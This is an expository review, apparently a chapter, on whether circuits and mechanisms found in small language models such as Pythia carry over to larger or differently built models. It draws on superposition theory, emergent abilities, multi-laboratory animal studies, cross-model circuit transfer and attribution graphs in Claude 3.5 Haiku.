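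In the simplest example in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a network can store two features in one dimension by making one positive and the other negative. If the two rarely occur together, a unit that responds only to positive numbers can detect the first, and a unit that responds only to negative numbers can detect the second.

Overlapping features interfere with each other, because reading one also picks up part of the others. Two random directions in d dimensions typically have an overlap (the dot product of two vectors of length 1) of about 1/√d. If k other features of the same strength are active, their combined interference is typically about √(k/d), compared with a signal of 1.

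| Width | Typical overlap | Interference from 50 other features |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.044 | 0.31 |
| 12,288 (GPT-3) | 0.009 | 0.06 |

In this example, a feature that is hard to read in the narrow network would be clear in the wide one, so a later component could use it only in the wide network.

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, propose that interference partly explains why larger models have lower loss. In their toy model, errors grow with the square of the overlap between features. The overlap is about 1/√d in a network of width d, so the errors shrink as 1/d. When all the features were in superposition, the loss was inversely proportional to the width for a broad range of feature frequencies. When the network stored only the most common features, the loss depended on how common the missing ones were.

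Liu and colleagues then examined four families of language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The vectors that the models use to score each possible next token overlapped roughly as the theory predicted. The part of the loss that depends on size was inversely proportional to the width raised to the power of 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1. These results are suggestive but not conclusive, because the toy model has no transformer layers and wider models usually have more layers too. Liu and colleagues expect the computation in those layers to limit models above 70 billion parameters, which developers have mostly enlarged by adding layers.

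The loss may change smoothly while the stored features change more fundamentally. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained the same kind of toy network on 10,000 equally common features, of which about 50 were active at a time. Narrow networks represented some features and left out the rest. As the width increased, the network represented more of them, until at a critical width it represented them all. If n is the number of features and k the average number active at once, the critical width is roughly proportional to:

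k · log(n / k)

The critical width here is about 265 (50 × log(200)) times a constant that depends on how much the features' strengths vary. Adding dimensions lowered the loss only slowly below the critical width, but above it the loss fell in inverse proportion to the width. When some features were rarer than others, narrow networks tended to leave out the rarest, and representing all the features fully required an even wider network.

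If language models behave similarly, a small one may contain no trace of a rare feature that a frontier model represents, and studying the small one more carefully would not help. This matters for safety because many of the behaviours researchers worry about are rare. However, the critical width applies to a network that only has to reproduce its input. Shi and colleagues describe theoretical results for certain families of logical tasks in which computing new features takes more width than storing them. A network might therefore be wide enough to represent a feature but much too narrow for the circuit that would use it.

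Superposition also depends on more than width. Liu and colleagues changed how many features a toy network of fixed width stored by changing the weight decay. As with learning rates, a trend across sizes is easiest to interpret if the other training settings scale consistently.

### Predicting a quantity and predicting a mechanism

Scaling can predict how much of a drug reaches the blood, but not what the drug will do there, as thalidomide shows. The drug caused severe limb defects in an estimated 10,000 babies before it was withdrawn in 1961. The rodents used to test its toxicity were largely resistant to this effect, while rabbits and primates are sensitive to it. Much of the difference comes from the structure of cereblon, a protein the drug binds to. Mallillin and colleagues explain that the developers' dose calculations were not at fault.

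Similarly, a loss curve can predict how well a larger model will predict text but not which circuits it will use. Simon and colleagues accept this limit. They want a theory that mainly describes averages over a whole network, and they compare that theory to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology. Liu and colleagues suggest that two models with the same loss but different degrees of superposition may differ in how well they reason or respond to reinforcement learning.

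Some properties of a mechanism are quantities, such as how far accuracy falls when researchers ablate the induction heads. In the three language models described earlier, extending the trend from the two smaller ones would have given the wrong prediction that accuracy would fall to chance in the largest. Three models are too few to show whether size caused the difference. Extending a trend from so few models has the same weakness as extending a line fitted to a few species, and researchers can test it the same way, by leaving out the largest model they have studied and checking whether the trend in the smaller ones predicts its result.

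Theophylline scales well across species because the same enzyme removes most of it in each one. To generalize from a circuit in a small model on similar grounds, researchers would need evidence that the larger model uses corresponding parts in the same way. They can't assume this, since circuits often involve more components in larger models, and factual recall in the Qwen2.5 models seems to rely on different components from those identified in earlier models.

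### Abilities that appear suddenly

Extrapolation from small models seems least likely to work for abilities they don't have. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models' results could not predict it. On simple arithmetic, for example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached about 13 billion parameters, and then their scores rose sharply.

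Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that researchers often create these jumps by their choice of metric. Suppose that a correct answer is ten tokens long and the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. If a test gives credit only when the whole answer is right, the expected score is p¹⁰:

| Accuracy on each token | Whole answers correct |
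|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 98% | 82% |

The model improves steadily in the first column, but in the second it seems to have no ability at first and then to gain it quickly. When Schaeffer and colleagues scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how close each answer was to the right one, the improvement was much smoother. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported in one large collection of tests appeared under two metrics, neither of which gives partial credit. The team also produced apparent jumps in image networks by using similarly strict scoring.

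This explains many of the reported jumps, and it gives researchers a reason to measure partial success in small models. Strict scores are still relevant. If a cyberattack needs ten steps and fails when any one goes wrong, the strict score in the second column is the one that matters for safety. Converting a smooth measure into a strict score also requires knowing how errors combine, and real errors are rarely independent. König and colleagues note that some attempts to predict benchmark scores from scaling laws have succeeded, while others have had mixed results.

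The choice of metric doesn't explain every jump either. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found that performance on some tasks stayed at chance until a model's loss fell below a certain level, even when they used smooth metrics.

The dispute is about scores, but jumps in score and changes in mechanism can occur separately. In the table above, the model could be using the same circuit throughout, only more reliably. In Guo and colleagues' toy network, the average loss falls continuously through the critical width, even though the network represents only some features on one side of it and every feature on the other.

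## Testing a mechanism across model sizes, random seeds and training checkpoints

Animal researchers sometimes run one experiment in several laboratories, because a treatment's effect can depend on conditions that a single laboratory never varies. Laboratories differ in their microbes, which made the difference in the wildlings, and also in noise, smells and handlers, so repeating an experiment elsewhere means testing somewhat different animals. Interpretability researchers have a similar reason to look for a circuit in more than one network.

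### What a second laboratory adds

In *Reproducibility of preclinical animal research improves with heterogeneity of study samples*, Voelkl, Vogt and colleagues (2018) estimated the benefit by simulation, using 440 published animal studies of 13 treatments for stroke, heart attack and breast cancer. Across 50 of these studies, cooling the animal after a stroke reduced the volume of dead brain tissue by an average of 47.8%, which the team took as the true effect. They then simulated 100,000 small studies, each with 12 treated and 12 untreated animals, and modelled the results of each on one of the 50 real studies.

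A 95% confidence interval should contain the true effect 95% of the time, but in these single-laboratory studies it did so only 48% of the time. Splitting the same 24 animals across two laboratories raised this coverage to 73%, across three to 83%, and across four to 87%. Across the 13 treatments, using two to four laboratories raised coverage by up to 42 percentage points, while using more animals in one laboratory lowered it.

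A simple formula shows why. Suppose that a treatment's effect varies between laboratories with a standard deviation of τ, and that s is the error from testing a limited number of animals. If k laboratories share the animals equally, the typical error of the estimate is:

√(τ²/k + s²)

Suppose τ is 10 percentage points and s is 5. A study in one laboratory then has a typical error of 11.2 points. Using four times as many animals there halves s but reduces the total error only to 10.3, whereas spreading the original number of animals over four laboratories reduces it to 7.1. Because the confidence interval reflects only s, the larger single-laboratory study also has a narrower interval, which misses the true effect more often than the smaller study's interval does.

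The formula also applies to a circuit. Testing one network on more sentences reduces s, but only examining more networks reduces the part that comes from τ.

The simulation probably overstates what a coordinated study would gain, because its "laboratories" differed in species, strain and procedure, while real partners usually agree on a protocol. Adding laboratories can also make a very small study miss more effects. With 12 animals in total, the share of missed effects rose from 30% with one laboratory to 36% with three. The true effect in the simulation is an average over rodents, so a more accurate estimate of it may still not predict the effect in patients.

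In *A systematic assessment of preclinical multilaboratory studies*, Hunniford, Grudniewicz and colleagues (2023) matched 14 of the 16 multi-laboratory studies they found with 100 single-laboratory studies of the same treatments. The single-laboratory effects were larger in 13 of the 14 comparisons, by an average of 0.72 standard deviations. But the multi-laboratory studies were also bigger (a median of 111 animals against 19) and more rigorous. For example, 94% of them assigned animals to groups at random, compared with 57% of the single-laboratory studies. Variation between laboratories should make single-laboratory results less reliable but not larger on average, so weak methods, small samples and selective publication probably explain more of the gap.

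### Pythia, PolyPythias and OLMo

Training a network again with a different seed, the number that fixes its random starting weights and the order of its data, is the closest equivalent to repeating an experiment in a second laboratory. Researchers can also vary a network's size while keeping nearly everything else the same. Biologists can't do this by comparing species, since a mouse, a dog and a monkey differ in much more than size. Researchers can also study one network at many stages of training by using checkpoints, which are copies saved during training.

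The Pythia suite has ten models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, trained on the same collection of English text. Training each model took 143,000 steps and covered about 300 billion tokens. The developers released 154 checkpoints per model: one from before training, one at each of steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one every thousand steps after that. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine more training runs at each of the five smallest sizes. In these runs, the seed changes both the starting weights and how the text is grouped into batches, so a difference between two runs could come from either.

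OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, is another open model family with saved checkpoints. Tigges and colleagues left it out of their study because some checkpoints were missing at the time. Trott names its successor, OLMo 2, as an option for future work.

| Suite | What researchers can vary | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Size and checkpoint | One run at each size |
| PolyPythias | Seed, size and checkpoint | Nothing above 410 million parameters |
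| OLMo | Checkpoint, under a different recipe from Pythia's | Many things differ from Pythia at once |

Van der Wal and colleagues found that runs of the same size reached similar accuracy, except for two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters, in which the loss suddenly spiked during training. Answers to individual questions varied more. On two sets of science questions, agreement between seeds settled at about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Two networks that differ only in their random seed and have nearly the same score can therefore make different mistakes, and a circuit that explains one network's mistakes may not explain the other's.

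### Four tasks in models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters

Tigges and colleagues searched for circuits throughout Pythia's training, using four tasks that other researchers had already studied.

| Task | Example | Correct continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | The sentence about John and Mary | "Mary" |
| Gendered pronouns | "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" | "he" |
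| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | Any number above 32 |
| Subject–verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | "are" |

For each model and checkpoint, they estimated how much corrupting each connection between components would change the result. They then looked for the smallest set of top-ranked connections, called a circuit, that preserved at least 80% of the whole model's performance. The estimates are approximate but fast enough to repeat over hundreds of checkpoints. The 80% threshold can hide some differences, since two circuits can both meet it while the remaining fifth of the performance comes from different sources.

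The heads appeared at similar points in training across model sizes. In most models, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens, and name mover heads appeared between 2 and 8 billion. Tigges and colleagues suggest that models learn the most common tasks first. If so, the similar timing is partly due to the Pythia models all being trained on the same text, and the heads might appear at different times in a suite trained on other text.

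Models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned the task with John and Mary fastest, while those with 6.9 billion and 12 billion learned it at about the same rate as the model with 160 million. A researcher who extended the trend from the smaller models would have wrongly predicted that the two largest would learn fastest.

The attention heads that performed the tasks changed during training. In Pythia-160m, one head in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. The model's main successor head, which makes the model more likely to output the next item in a series (such as "Friday" after "Thursday"), lost that role near the end of training as another head took it over. The model's performance on the tasks remained stable.

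Tigges and colleagues tested whether the method had changed along with the heads by dividing the circuit for John and Mary into three stages: detecting the repeated name, turning attention away from it, and favouring the other name. At each checkpoint they reclassified the heads and measured how much of the effect at each stage came from heads of the expected types. The shares stayed steady through training in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at above 70% for the last stage and generally above 50% for the others. Unlike the larger models, Pythia-160m did not use duplicate token heads.

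This is good evidence that the broad method persists across sizes. But classifying the heads again each time tests whether some heads fill each role, not whether the same heads do. And if the classified heads account for 50% of the effect, heads that nobody has identified produce the other half.

Circuits also had more components in larger models. The correlation between model size and the number of components ranged from 0.6 for the pronoun task to 0.9 for the greater-than task. Tigges and colleagues found that more heads took on the same role as models grew, rather than each head becoming more specialized. If several heads do what one head does in a small model, ablating one of them should matter less, so the effect of an ablation may not carry over even when the larger model uses the same method.

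### A head that hurts in GPT-2 and helps in Pythia

Copy suppression heads reduce the probability of words that appeared earlier in the text and that the model is already predicting. In GPT-2 small, they are the negative name movers, which lower the score of "Mary", the right answer. Tigges and colleagues found that they improve performance in Pythia. By the time these heads act, Pythia is strongly predicting both names, and the heads lower the score of the one that has appeared more often, "John".

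The heads follow the same rule in both families, but ablating them should widen the gap between the right and wrong names in GPT-2 small and narrow it in Pythia. A prediction of the ablation's effect in Pythia based on GPT-2 small would therefore have the wrong sign. Size can't explain the difference, because Pythia-160m is only slightly larger than GPT-2 small. The two families had different training data and somewhat different designs, and the published circuit comes from a single run of GPT-2 small, so the seed may also have contributed.

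The reversal also affects the rest of the circuit. In Pythia, the S-inhibition heads guide the name movers but not the copy suppression heads. Disabling the S-inhibition heads would therefore leave the copy suppression heads' contribution to the right answer largely intact.

*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) followed a suppression head through the training of a model with 160 million parameters. At step 2,000, when the model was doing worse than chance, the head gave under 1% of its attention to a word's second mention. By step 3,000, as the model recovered, this had risen to 85%. In a model with 410 million parameters, the corresponding head's share rose from 6% to 72% over the same period, then fell to 34% by the end of training. The study chose each head from the finished model and traced it back through training, so it could not show whether another head had played the same role earlier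 and then stopped.

### Circuits that change after the behaviour has settled

The turnover in Pythia-160m might have been a quirk of one run. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues checked this for subject–verb agreement in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), using ten seeds of Pythia-410m and one run of Pythia-1b. They tested the models on pairs such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet", and counted a pair as correct only if the model preferred the right verb in both. Median accuracy across the ten seeds was 96.9% by step 2,000, less than 2% of the way through training, and 91.7% at the end.

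The circuit kept changing long after step 2,000. In Pythia-1b, two heads in layer 15 at first carried the information about whether the subject was singular or plural. By step 18,000, a head in layer 13 had become the most important, and it stayed the most important. None of the 11 models had the same three most important heads at step 2,000 as at the end of training.

The neurons changed less than the heads. Yao and colleagues ranked the neurons active at the subject and counted how many it took to control at least half of the model's preference between the verbs. In Pythia-1b this took 21 neurons at step 18,000, and 18 of those were still in the corresponding set at the end of training. But many of the circuit's neurons had switched from working with a head in layer 15 to working with the one in layer 13. The circuit would therefore look stable in a comparison of neurons but replaced in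 a comparison of heads.

In most runs, the number of neurons required fell during the first half of training and then levelled off. In the two Pythia-410m runs with loss spikes, the number rose sharply again at about the time of the spikes.

For the finished Pythia-1b, the team reduced the main route to 18 neurons and one head. They tested it with the logit difference between the right verb and the wrong one, a gap of 3.48 for the whole model. Replacing the circuit's activity with its average lowered the gap to 0.76, so the circuit's necessity was:

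(3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48 = 78%

For sufficiency, they inserted the circuit's activity from the other sentence of the pair. A complete switch of preference would have taken the gap to −3.48. It reached −2.29, which is 83% of the way:

(3.48 + 2.29) / (3.48 + 3.48) = 83%

The team found this circuit using artificial sentences, but it did almost as well on Wikipedia sentences, with a necessity of 73% and a sufficiency of 82%. They chose some of its neurons by hand and do not regard it as the complete mechanism, because one of the layer 15 heads still carries part of the information.

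These results suggest that further training can change which heads are important without visibly changing behaviour, although the broad method is likely to persist for longer. Researchers should therefore check the heads again before relying on an ablation.

An intermediate checkpoint of a large model may be a better guide to the finished model than a smaller, fully trained model is. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, cite evidence that intermediate checkpoints predicted what a model would have memorized by the end of training better than smaller, fully trained models did. Nobody has made the same comparison for circuits, although Pythia's checkpoints would allow it.

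### When heads appear and where

Trott compared nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, and found that previous token heads appear at similar times but often in different layers. Trott ran sentences from ten English stories through each model and measured the share of attention each head gave to the previous token. At every size, the strongest head's share began to rise around step 1,000, or 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all the runs accounted for 95% of the variation. In larger models the rise tended to start earlier, was steeper and reached a higher peak.

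In the models with 14 million parameters, the heads formed in layer 3 in some runs and in layer 4 in others. A researcher who wanted to find one in a new model would know when to look but would have to search several layers.

The 95% is less impressive than it sounds, because any group of curves that start low, rise at about the same time and then level off will fit a single curve well. Few of Trott's 16 checkpoints came after step 1,000, so Trott could easily have missed late turnover like that found by Yao and colleagues. Trott also identified the heads by where they attend and did not test their function.

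Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, compared all the attention heads in a network instead of one type. They trained 26 configurations of small GPT-style models, most of them 50 times each with different seeds. For each head, they found the head with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of each of the other runs, then averaged the similarity scores, where 1 means identical. In one eight-layer model, the average score was about 1.0 in the first layer but 0.70 in the fifth. Attention weights are never negative, so even unrelated heads score above zero, and 0.70 may be a weaker match than it appears.

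The dip in the middle layers was larger in deeper models. That is a bad sign for matching individual heads in frontier models, which have many more layers than the 12 in the deepest network tested. Researchers can't ignore the unstable heads, because in later layers these tended to matter more than the other heads in their layer. More encouragingly, adding weight decay made heads considerably more consistent between runs, and the residual stream was more consistent than the heads. Two networks may therefore pass similar information from layer to layer while dividing the work among their heads differently.

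Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers repeat an analysis with several seeds and report the fragile findings along with the robust ones. Rerunning an interpretability method on the same network with a new seed shows how noisy the method is, much like measuring the same rats twice. Researchers can tell whether the circuit itself depends on chance only by retraining the network with a different seed.

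### What the suites leave untested

Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that even small models can do. They needed such tasks to compare models across sizes, but the choice probably biases the results towards consistency. They expect that harder tasks, which small models can't do at all, may allow more varied methods. The abilities that most concern safety researchers are more likely to involve these harder tasks.

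A model may use several circuits for even an easy task. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) found that the circuits Gemma-2 2B uses for addition fall into about five families, depending on how many digits each number has. In some cases, the model's accuracy differed by more than 20 percentage points depending on whether the longer number came first. So a circuit found with one type of sum may not apply to another, even in the same checkpoint.

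Pythia has only one run at each size above 410 million parameters, so a difference between its 1-billion and 2.8-billion-parameter models could be due to the seed rather than the size. Seeds may also matter more in larger models. Van der Wal and colleagues found no outliers among 40 runs at the four smallest sizes, but two among the ten at 410 million. Training several seeds of a much larger model would help to test this, but it would be expensive.

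All of these circuits come from models with at most 2.8 billion parameters, and the comparisons between seeds stop at 410 million. They also cover only the initial training on text.

Biderman and colleagues point out that researchers who compare seeds implicitly treat the differences between them as noise. That is reasonable if the small networks serve as exemplars, but not if they serve as surrogates for a deployed model, which comes from one particular training run. Suppose all ten seeds of a small model contain a certain circuit. At 95% confidence, as many as 26% of further runs could still lack it, because if 26% of runs lacked the circuit, ten runs in a row would all have it about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). That limit applies only to new runs of the same size and recipe, and the ten seeds alone set no limit for a larger model.

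## Testing across architectures and in frontier-scale models

Like a mouse and a person, a Pythia model and a frontier model differ in far more than size. Since Pythia, developers have changed the design of attention, the pretraining text and the post-training. Researchers have to compare different model families or study large models directly to find out whether a circuit still appears when the architecture and training change.

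### Pythia and Qwen2.5

In ordinary attention, each head computes its own queries, keys and values. Grouped-query attention saves memory by making several heads share one set of keys and values, and most deployed frontier models use it or something similar. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) compared three Pythia models, which use ordinary attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. Venkatesh ablated heads one after another, starting with the most damaging, and counted how many ablations it took to destroy 80% of the performance on three tasks.

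| Model | John and Mary | Repeated random tokens | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | More than 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The last column covers only facts that every model in the family could recall. Qwen2.5 needed fewer ablations on every task, and Venkatesh concludes that architecture is a better predictor than size of how concentrated a circuit is.

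Size still mattered within Qwen2.5. Ablating every head in layer 0, the first layer, cut accuracy on facts by 36% in the model with 0.5 billion parameters, but by 97% and 93% in those with 1.5 and 7 billion. In the smallest model, the most important head was in layer 4. Factual recall therefore seems to move to the first layer somewhere between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, so a researcher who had mapped it in the smallest model would have looked in the wrong place in a model only three times as large. (Venkatesh's text says that the smallest model's circuit took eight ablations to break, while the results table says one, so the change of location is better supported than any change in concentration.)

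The comparison does not show that grouped attention is the cause. Venkatesh acknowledges that the two families also differ in their training text, tokenizers and training procedures. For factual recall, even the prompts differed, since Qwen2.5 answered questions and Pythia completed sentences. The counts are not quite comparable, because removing one shared set of values in Qwen2.5 affects six or seven heads at once. The preferences Venkatesh tried to eliminate were also weak. On the sentences about John and Mary, the six models favoured the right name by odds ranging from 1.3 to 1 to 3.9 to 1, compared with about 35 to 1 for GPT-2 small in the original study.

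A count of one may also reflect general damage instead of a compact circuit. Every later layer can read what layer 0 writes, so disabling a head there could disrupt how the model processes any text. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, layer 0 was the most important layer for both names and facts, as expected if removing it damaged the model generally. As a control on the names task, Venkatesh ablated a random head from the middle layers, which did no harm. A more informative control would be to ablate a different head in layer 0, along with a check that the damaged model can still predict ordinary text.

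### Are there induction heads in Pythia-160M?

Venkatesh found no working induction circuit in Pythia-160M, but *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) lists five prominent induction heads in that model, three of them in layer 5. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) reports that induction heads appear around step 1,000 in all seven Pythia models it covers, which fits the timing Tigges and colleagues found.

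Venkatesh's figures suggest how both can be right. Pythia-160M failed the test, giving the correct token a probability roughly 2,000 times lower than random guessing. But its strongest head scored 0.672, which seems to be the share of its attention that went to the correct token. The model probably had the heads, with something else determining its output on these artificial sequences. A small model's failure to show a behaviour is therefore weak evidence that it lacks the parts needed for it.

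Attention heads can also compensate for one another. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports that some heads' induction scores rose as others fell in Pythia-160M, while the scores mostly moved in the same direction in the 14-million-parameter model. If compensation becomes more common with size, ablating single heads will miss more of their contributions in larger models.

### Comparing two numbers

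Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, asked six models of 1.7 to 9 billion parameters questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?" Each model answered at least 98% correctly. To find where the answer arises, they copied each attention head's output from one question into a run on the same question with the numbers swapped, and measured how far the answer shifted.

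In four Qwen models from two generations, one or two heads in a single layer had the largest effect. When the models' internal states were reduced to two dimensions, questions with the answer "yes" and those with the answer "no" overlapped before that layer and separated clearly after it, so the heads seem to create the signal. In Llama 3 8B, the two groups were already separate by layer 13, although the most influential head was in layer 15. In Gemma 2 9B, they began to separate at layer 18, seven layers before the most influential head. The most influential heads in Llama and Gemma therefore appear to pass on an answer already computed in earlier layers.

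This is good evidence that models with nearly identical accuracy can compute the same thing at different stages. Bhardia and colleagues also conclude that Llama distributes the computation across more heads than the Qwen models do, but their figures support that less well. Llama's top head had 2.6 times the effect of its second, compared with 1.7 times in Qwen2.5-7B. A two-dimensional summary can also miss a signal in other dimensions.

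On this task, a small Qwen model was a better guide to a Qwen model four times its size than to a Llama model slightly larger than the bigger Qwen model. Choosing a small model from the target's own family may matter more than choosing one close to it in size.

### Mapping a circuit from a small model to a larger one

Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, tried to predict a larger model's circuit from a smaller one's:

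1. Score every attention head and MLP in the small model by its importance to a task.
2. Multiply those scores by a matrix to get predicted scores for the components of the large model.
3. Run the large model on a corrupted prompt, restoring each component's normal output in proportion to its predicted score. Adjust the matrix until the model gives its normal answer with few components restored.

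The matrix is a learned version of the key that Sartori requires, because it translates parts of one model into parts of another. To judge a predicted circuit, the team kept different numbers of top-ranked components and averaged the faithfulness. A random matrix scored about 0.25. These are the results for multiple-choice questions:

| Small model → large model | Predicted circuit | Circuit found directly | Ratio | Ratio after subtracting the random score |
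|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1B → 3B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 103% | 105% |
| Llama 3, 1B → 8B | 0.51 | 1.02 | 50% | 34% |
| Llama 3, 3B → 8B | 0.46 | 1.02 | 45% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B → 1.5B | 0.30 | 1.07 | 28% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B → 3B | 0.37 | 1.13 | 33% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B → 3B | 0.33 | 1.13 | 29% | 6% |

Shao and colleagues report the first ratio. The second is fairer because a random matrix would already get about a quarter of the direct score in most rows. The second ratio shows that almost nothing carried over between the Qwen2.5 models.

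The 103% is also less impressive than it looks, because it compares the predictions with a direct method that did badly in the 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Predictions from the 1-billion model scored about the same there as in the 8-billion model.

The small model's circuit contributed useful information in the Llama models. When the team scrambled the circuit's scores, the result for multiple-choice questions fell from 0.48 to 0.27. Matching layers by relative depth, without any learning, scored 0.25, no better than chance. Olsson and colleagues had already seen that depth is an unreliable guide, since induction heads formed in the last layer of their small attention-only models but mostly in the first half of models with 24 and 40 layers.

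Shao and colleagues' matrix can predict a circuit for a task it wasn't trained on, which could save work once the matrix has been learned. But learning it requires many interventions in the large model, so researchers cannot use the method to study a model they have no access to.

### Circuits in Chinchilla and Claude 3.5 Haiku

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) was the first detailed circuit study of a very large language model, the 70-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla. It examined how the model, once it knows the answer to a multiple-choice question, picks the matching letter. The 1- and 7-billion-parameter versions chose the right letter about 25% of the time, which is chance, while the largest did so 68% of the time, so no smaller Chinchilla model could have been used to study this ability. The team suspects that the ability appeared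 only in the largest model because such questions were rare in the training text, not because the task is hard for a small network.

The team found 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLPs) that accounted for 80% of the total direct effect in favor of the right letter. The most important heads attended to the correct letter and copied it to the output, much as name movers copy "Mary". Earlier heads carried information from the text of the correct answer.

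Lieberum and colleagues then proposed that the copying heads find the letter by its place in the list, so that B is the second item. When they replaced A to D with random letters, a simplified version of the heads based on this idea recovered only a third to a half of the performance. With the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla did the task badly and the heads seemed not to contribute. The methods developed on small models worked on a model with 70 billion parameters, but the explanation they produced did not fully hold even when the questions changed slightly.

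Anthropic later developed a method that works with more interpretable units than whole heads and MLPs. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how it explains a model's response to one prompt:

1. Train a set of artificial units, called features, to reproduce the outputs of the MLPs, with only a few active at a time.
2. Substitute the features for the MLPs, keep the attention weights from the original run, and add a correction for whatever the features fail to reproduce.
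3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. The resulting network of contributions is called an attribution graph.
4. Remove the least important parts. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and other nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained.
5. Suppress or activate features in the original model, and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

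Lindsey and colleagues used this method, with 30 million features, to study addition and other tasks in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model activated features for Texas and then for Austin, while also using a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". When writing rhyming couplets, the model often chose candidate rhymes before starting the second line. Injecting a different planned word made the line end in that word in 70% of 25 poems.

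The method gave a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts the team tried. The published cases are successes, and the team warns that these cases capture only a small fraction of what the model does. Ameisen and colleagues also tested the features without corrections in an 18-layer model. The features predicted the same next token as the original model on half of a set of prompts that excluded the easiest ones.

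Attribution graphs keep the attention weights fixed, so they show what information a head moves but not why the head attends where it does. This is a particular problem for comparisons with smaller models. The central step in GPT-2 small's circuit for the John and Mary sentences is turning attention away from "John", and an attribution graph could not show whether Claude 3.5 Haiku does the same.

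Lindsey and colleagues also compared Claude 3.5 Haiku with a smaller model by giving both the same paragraphs in English, French and Chinese. Claude 3.5 Haiku used the same features across languages more often than the smaller model did, especially when the languages had different scripts. A researcher who had studied only the smaller model would have underestimated how much the larger one processes meaning independently of language. But the two models may differ in more than size, so size may not be the cause.

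### What frontier models have that small suites lack

Besides grouped attention, frontier models may have mixture-of-experts layers, instruction tuning and long reinforcement learning, none of which the Pythia models have. Researchers have some evidence on how each affects mechanisms, but most of it comes from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

A mixture-of-experts layer contains many alternative MLPs and sends each token through only a few. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) compares OLMoE, which has such layers, with Pythia and OLMo models of similar size that do not. In all three, the set of induction heads changed considerably during training. Of the heads that were in either the first or the final set, 29% were in both for OLMoE and 33% for the other two. In OLMo, the first heads remained induction heads and more joined them, while in Pythia and OLMoE, other heads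 replaced some of the first ones. OLMoE's two strongest early heads had almost completely stopped acting as induction heads by the end. Mixture-of-experts layers made little difference to how much the first and final sets overlapped. But this measure covers only attention heads, and a larger change seems more likely in the MLPs, which the experts replace.

Fine-tuning can create new mechanisms. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku had a general feature for harmful requests, which drew on many narrower features for particular kinds of harm. The narrower features were active mainly on ordinary text and the general one mainly in conversations with a user, so the team concluded that the general feature had formed during fine-tuning. A model that had only been pretrained would probably have the narrower features but not the general one that leads to a refusal.

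In *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Kong, Lee and Jo (2026) studied a more drastic change. Developers had retrained two 7-billion-parameter models to fill in missing words in any order instead of writing from left to right. For each task, the team compared the 1,000 most important connections before and after retraining.

| Task | Model before retraining | Overlap of connections | Average layer before | Average layer after |
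|---|---|---|---|---|
| John and Mary | Qwen2.5 | 0.19 | 17.5 | 20.4 |
| John and Mary | Llama 2 | 0.09 | 18.2 | 19.8 |
| Reaching a target number | Qwen2.5 | 0.01 | 16.5 | 4.8 |
| Reaching a target number | Llama 2 | 0.03 | 17.1 | 5.3 |

The last task, combining given numbers into a sum that equals a target, requires looking ahead, and its computation moved to much earlier layers. Kong and colleagues describe the mechanism for the John and Mary task as largely preserved. Its depth was largely preserved, but most of its top connections changed. The models started with all of their predecessors' parameters, so inheriting parameters does not guarantee that the important connections survive.

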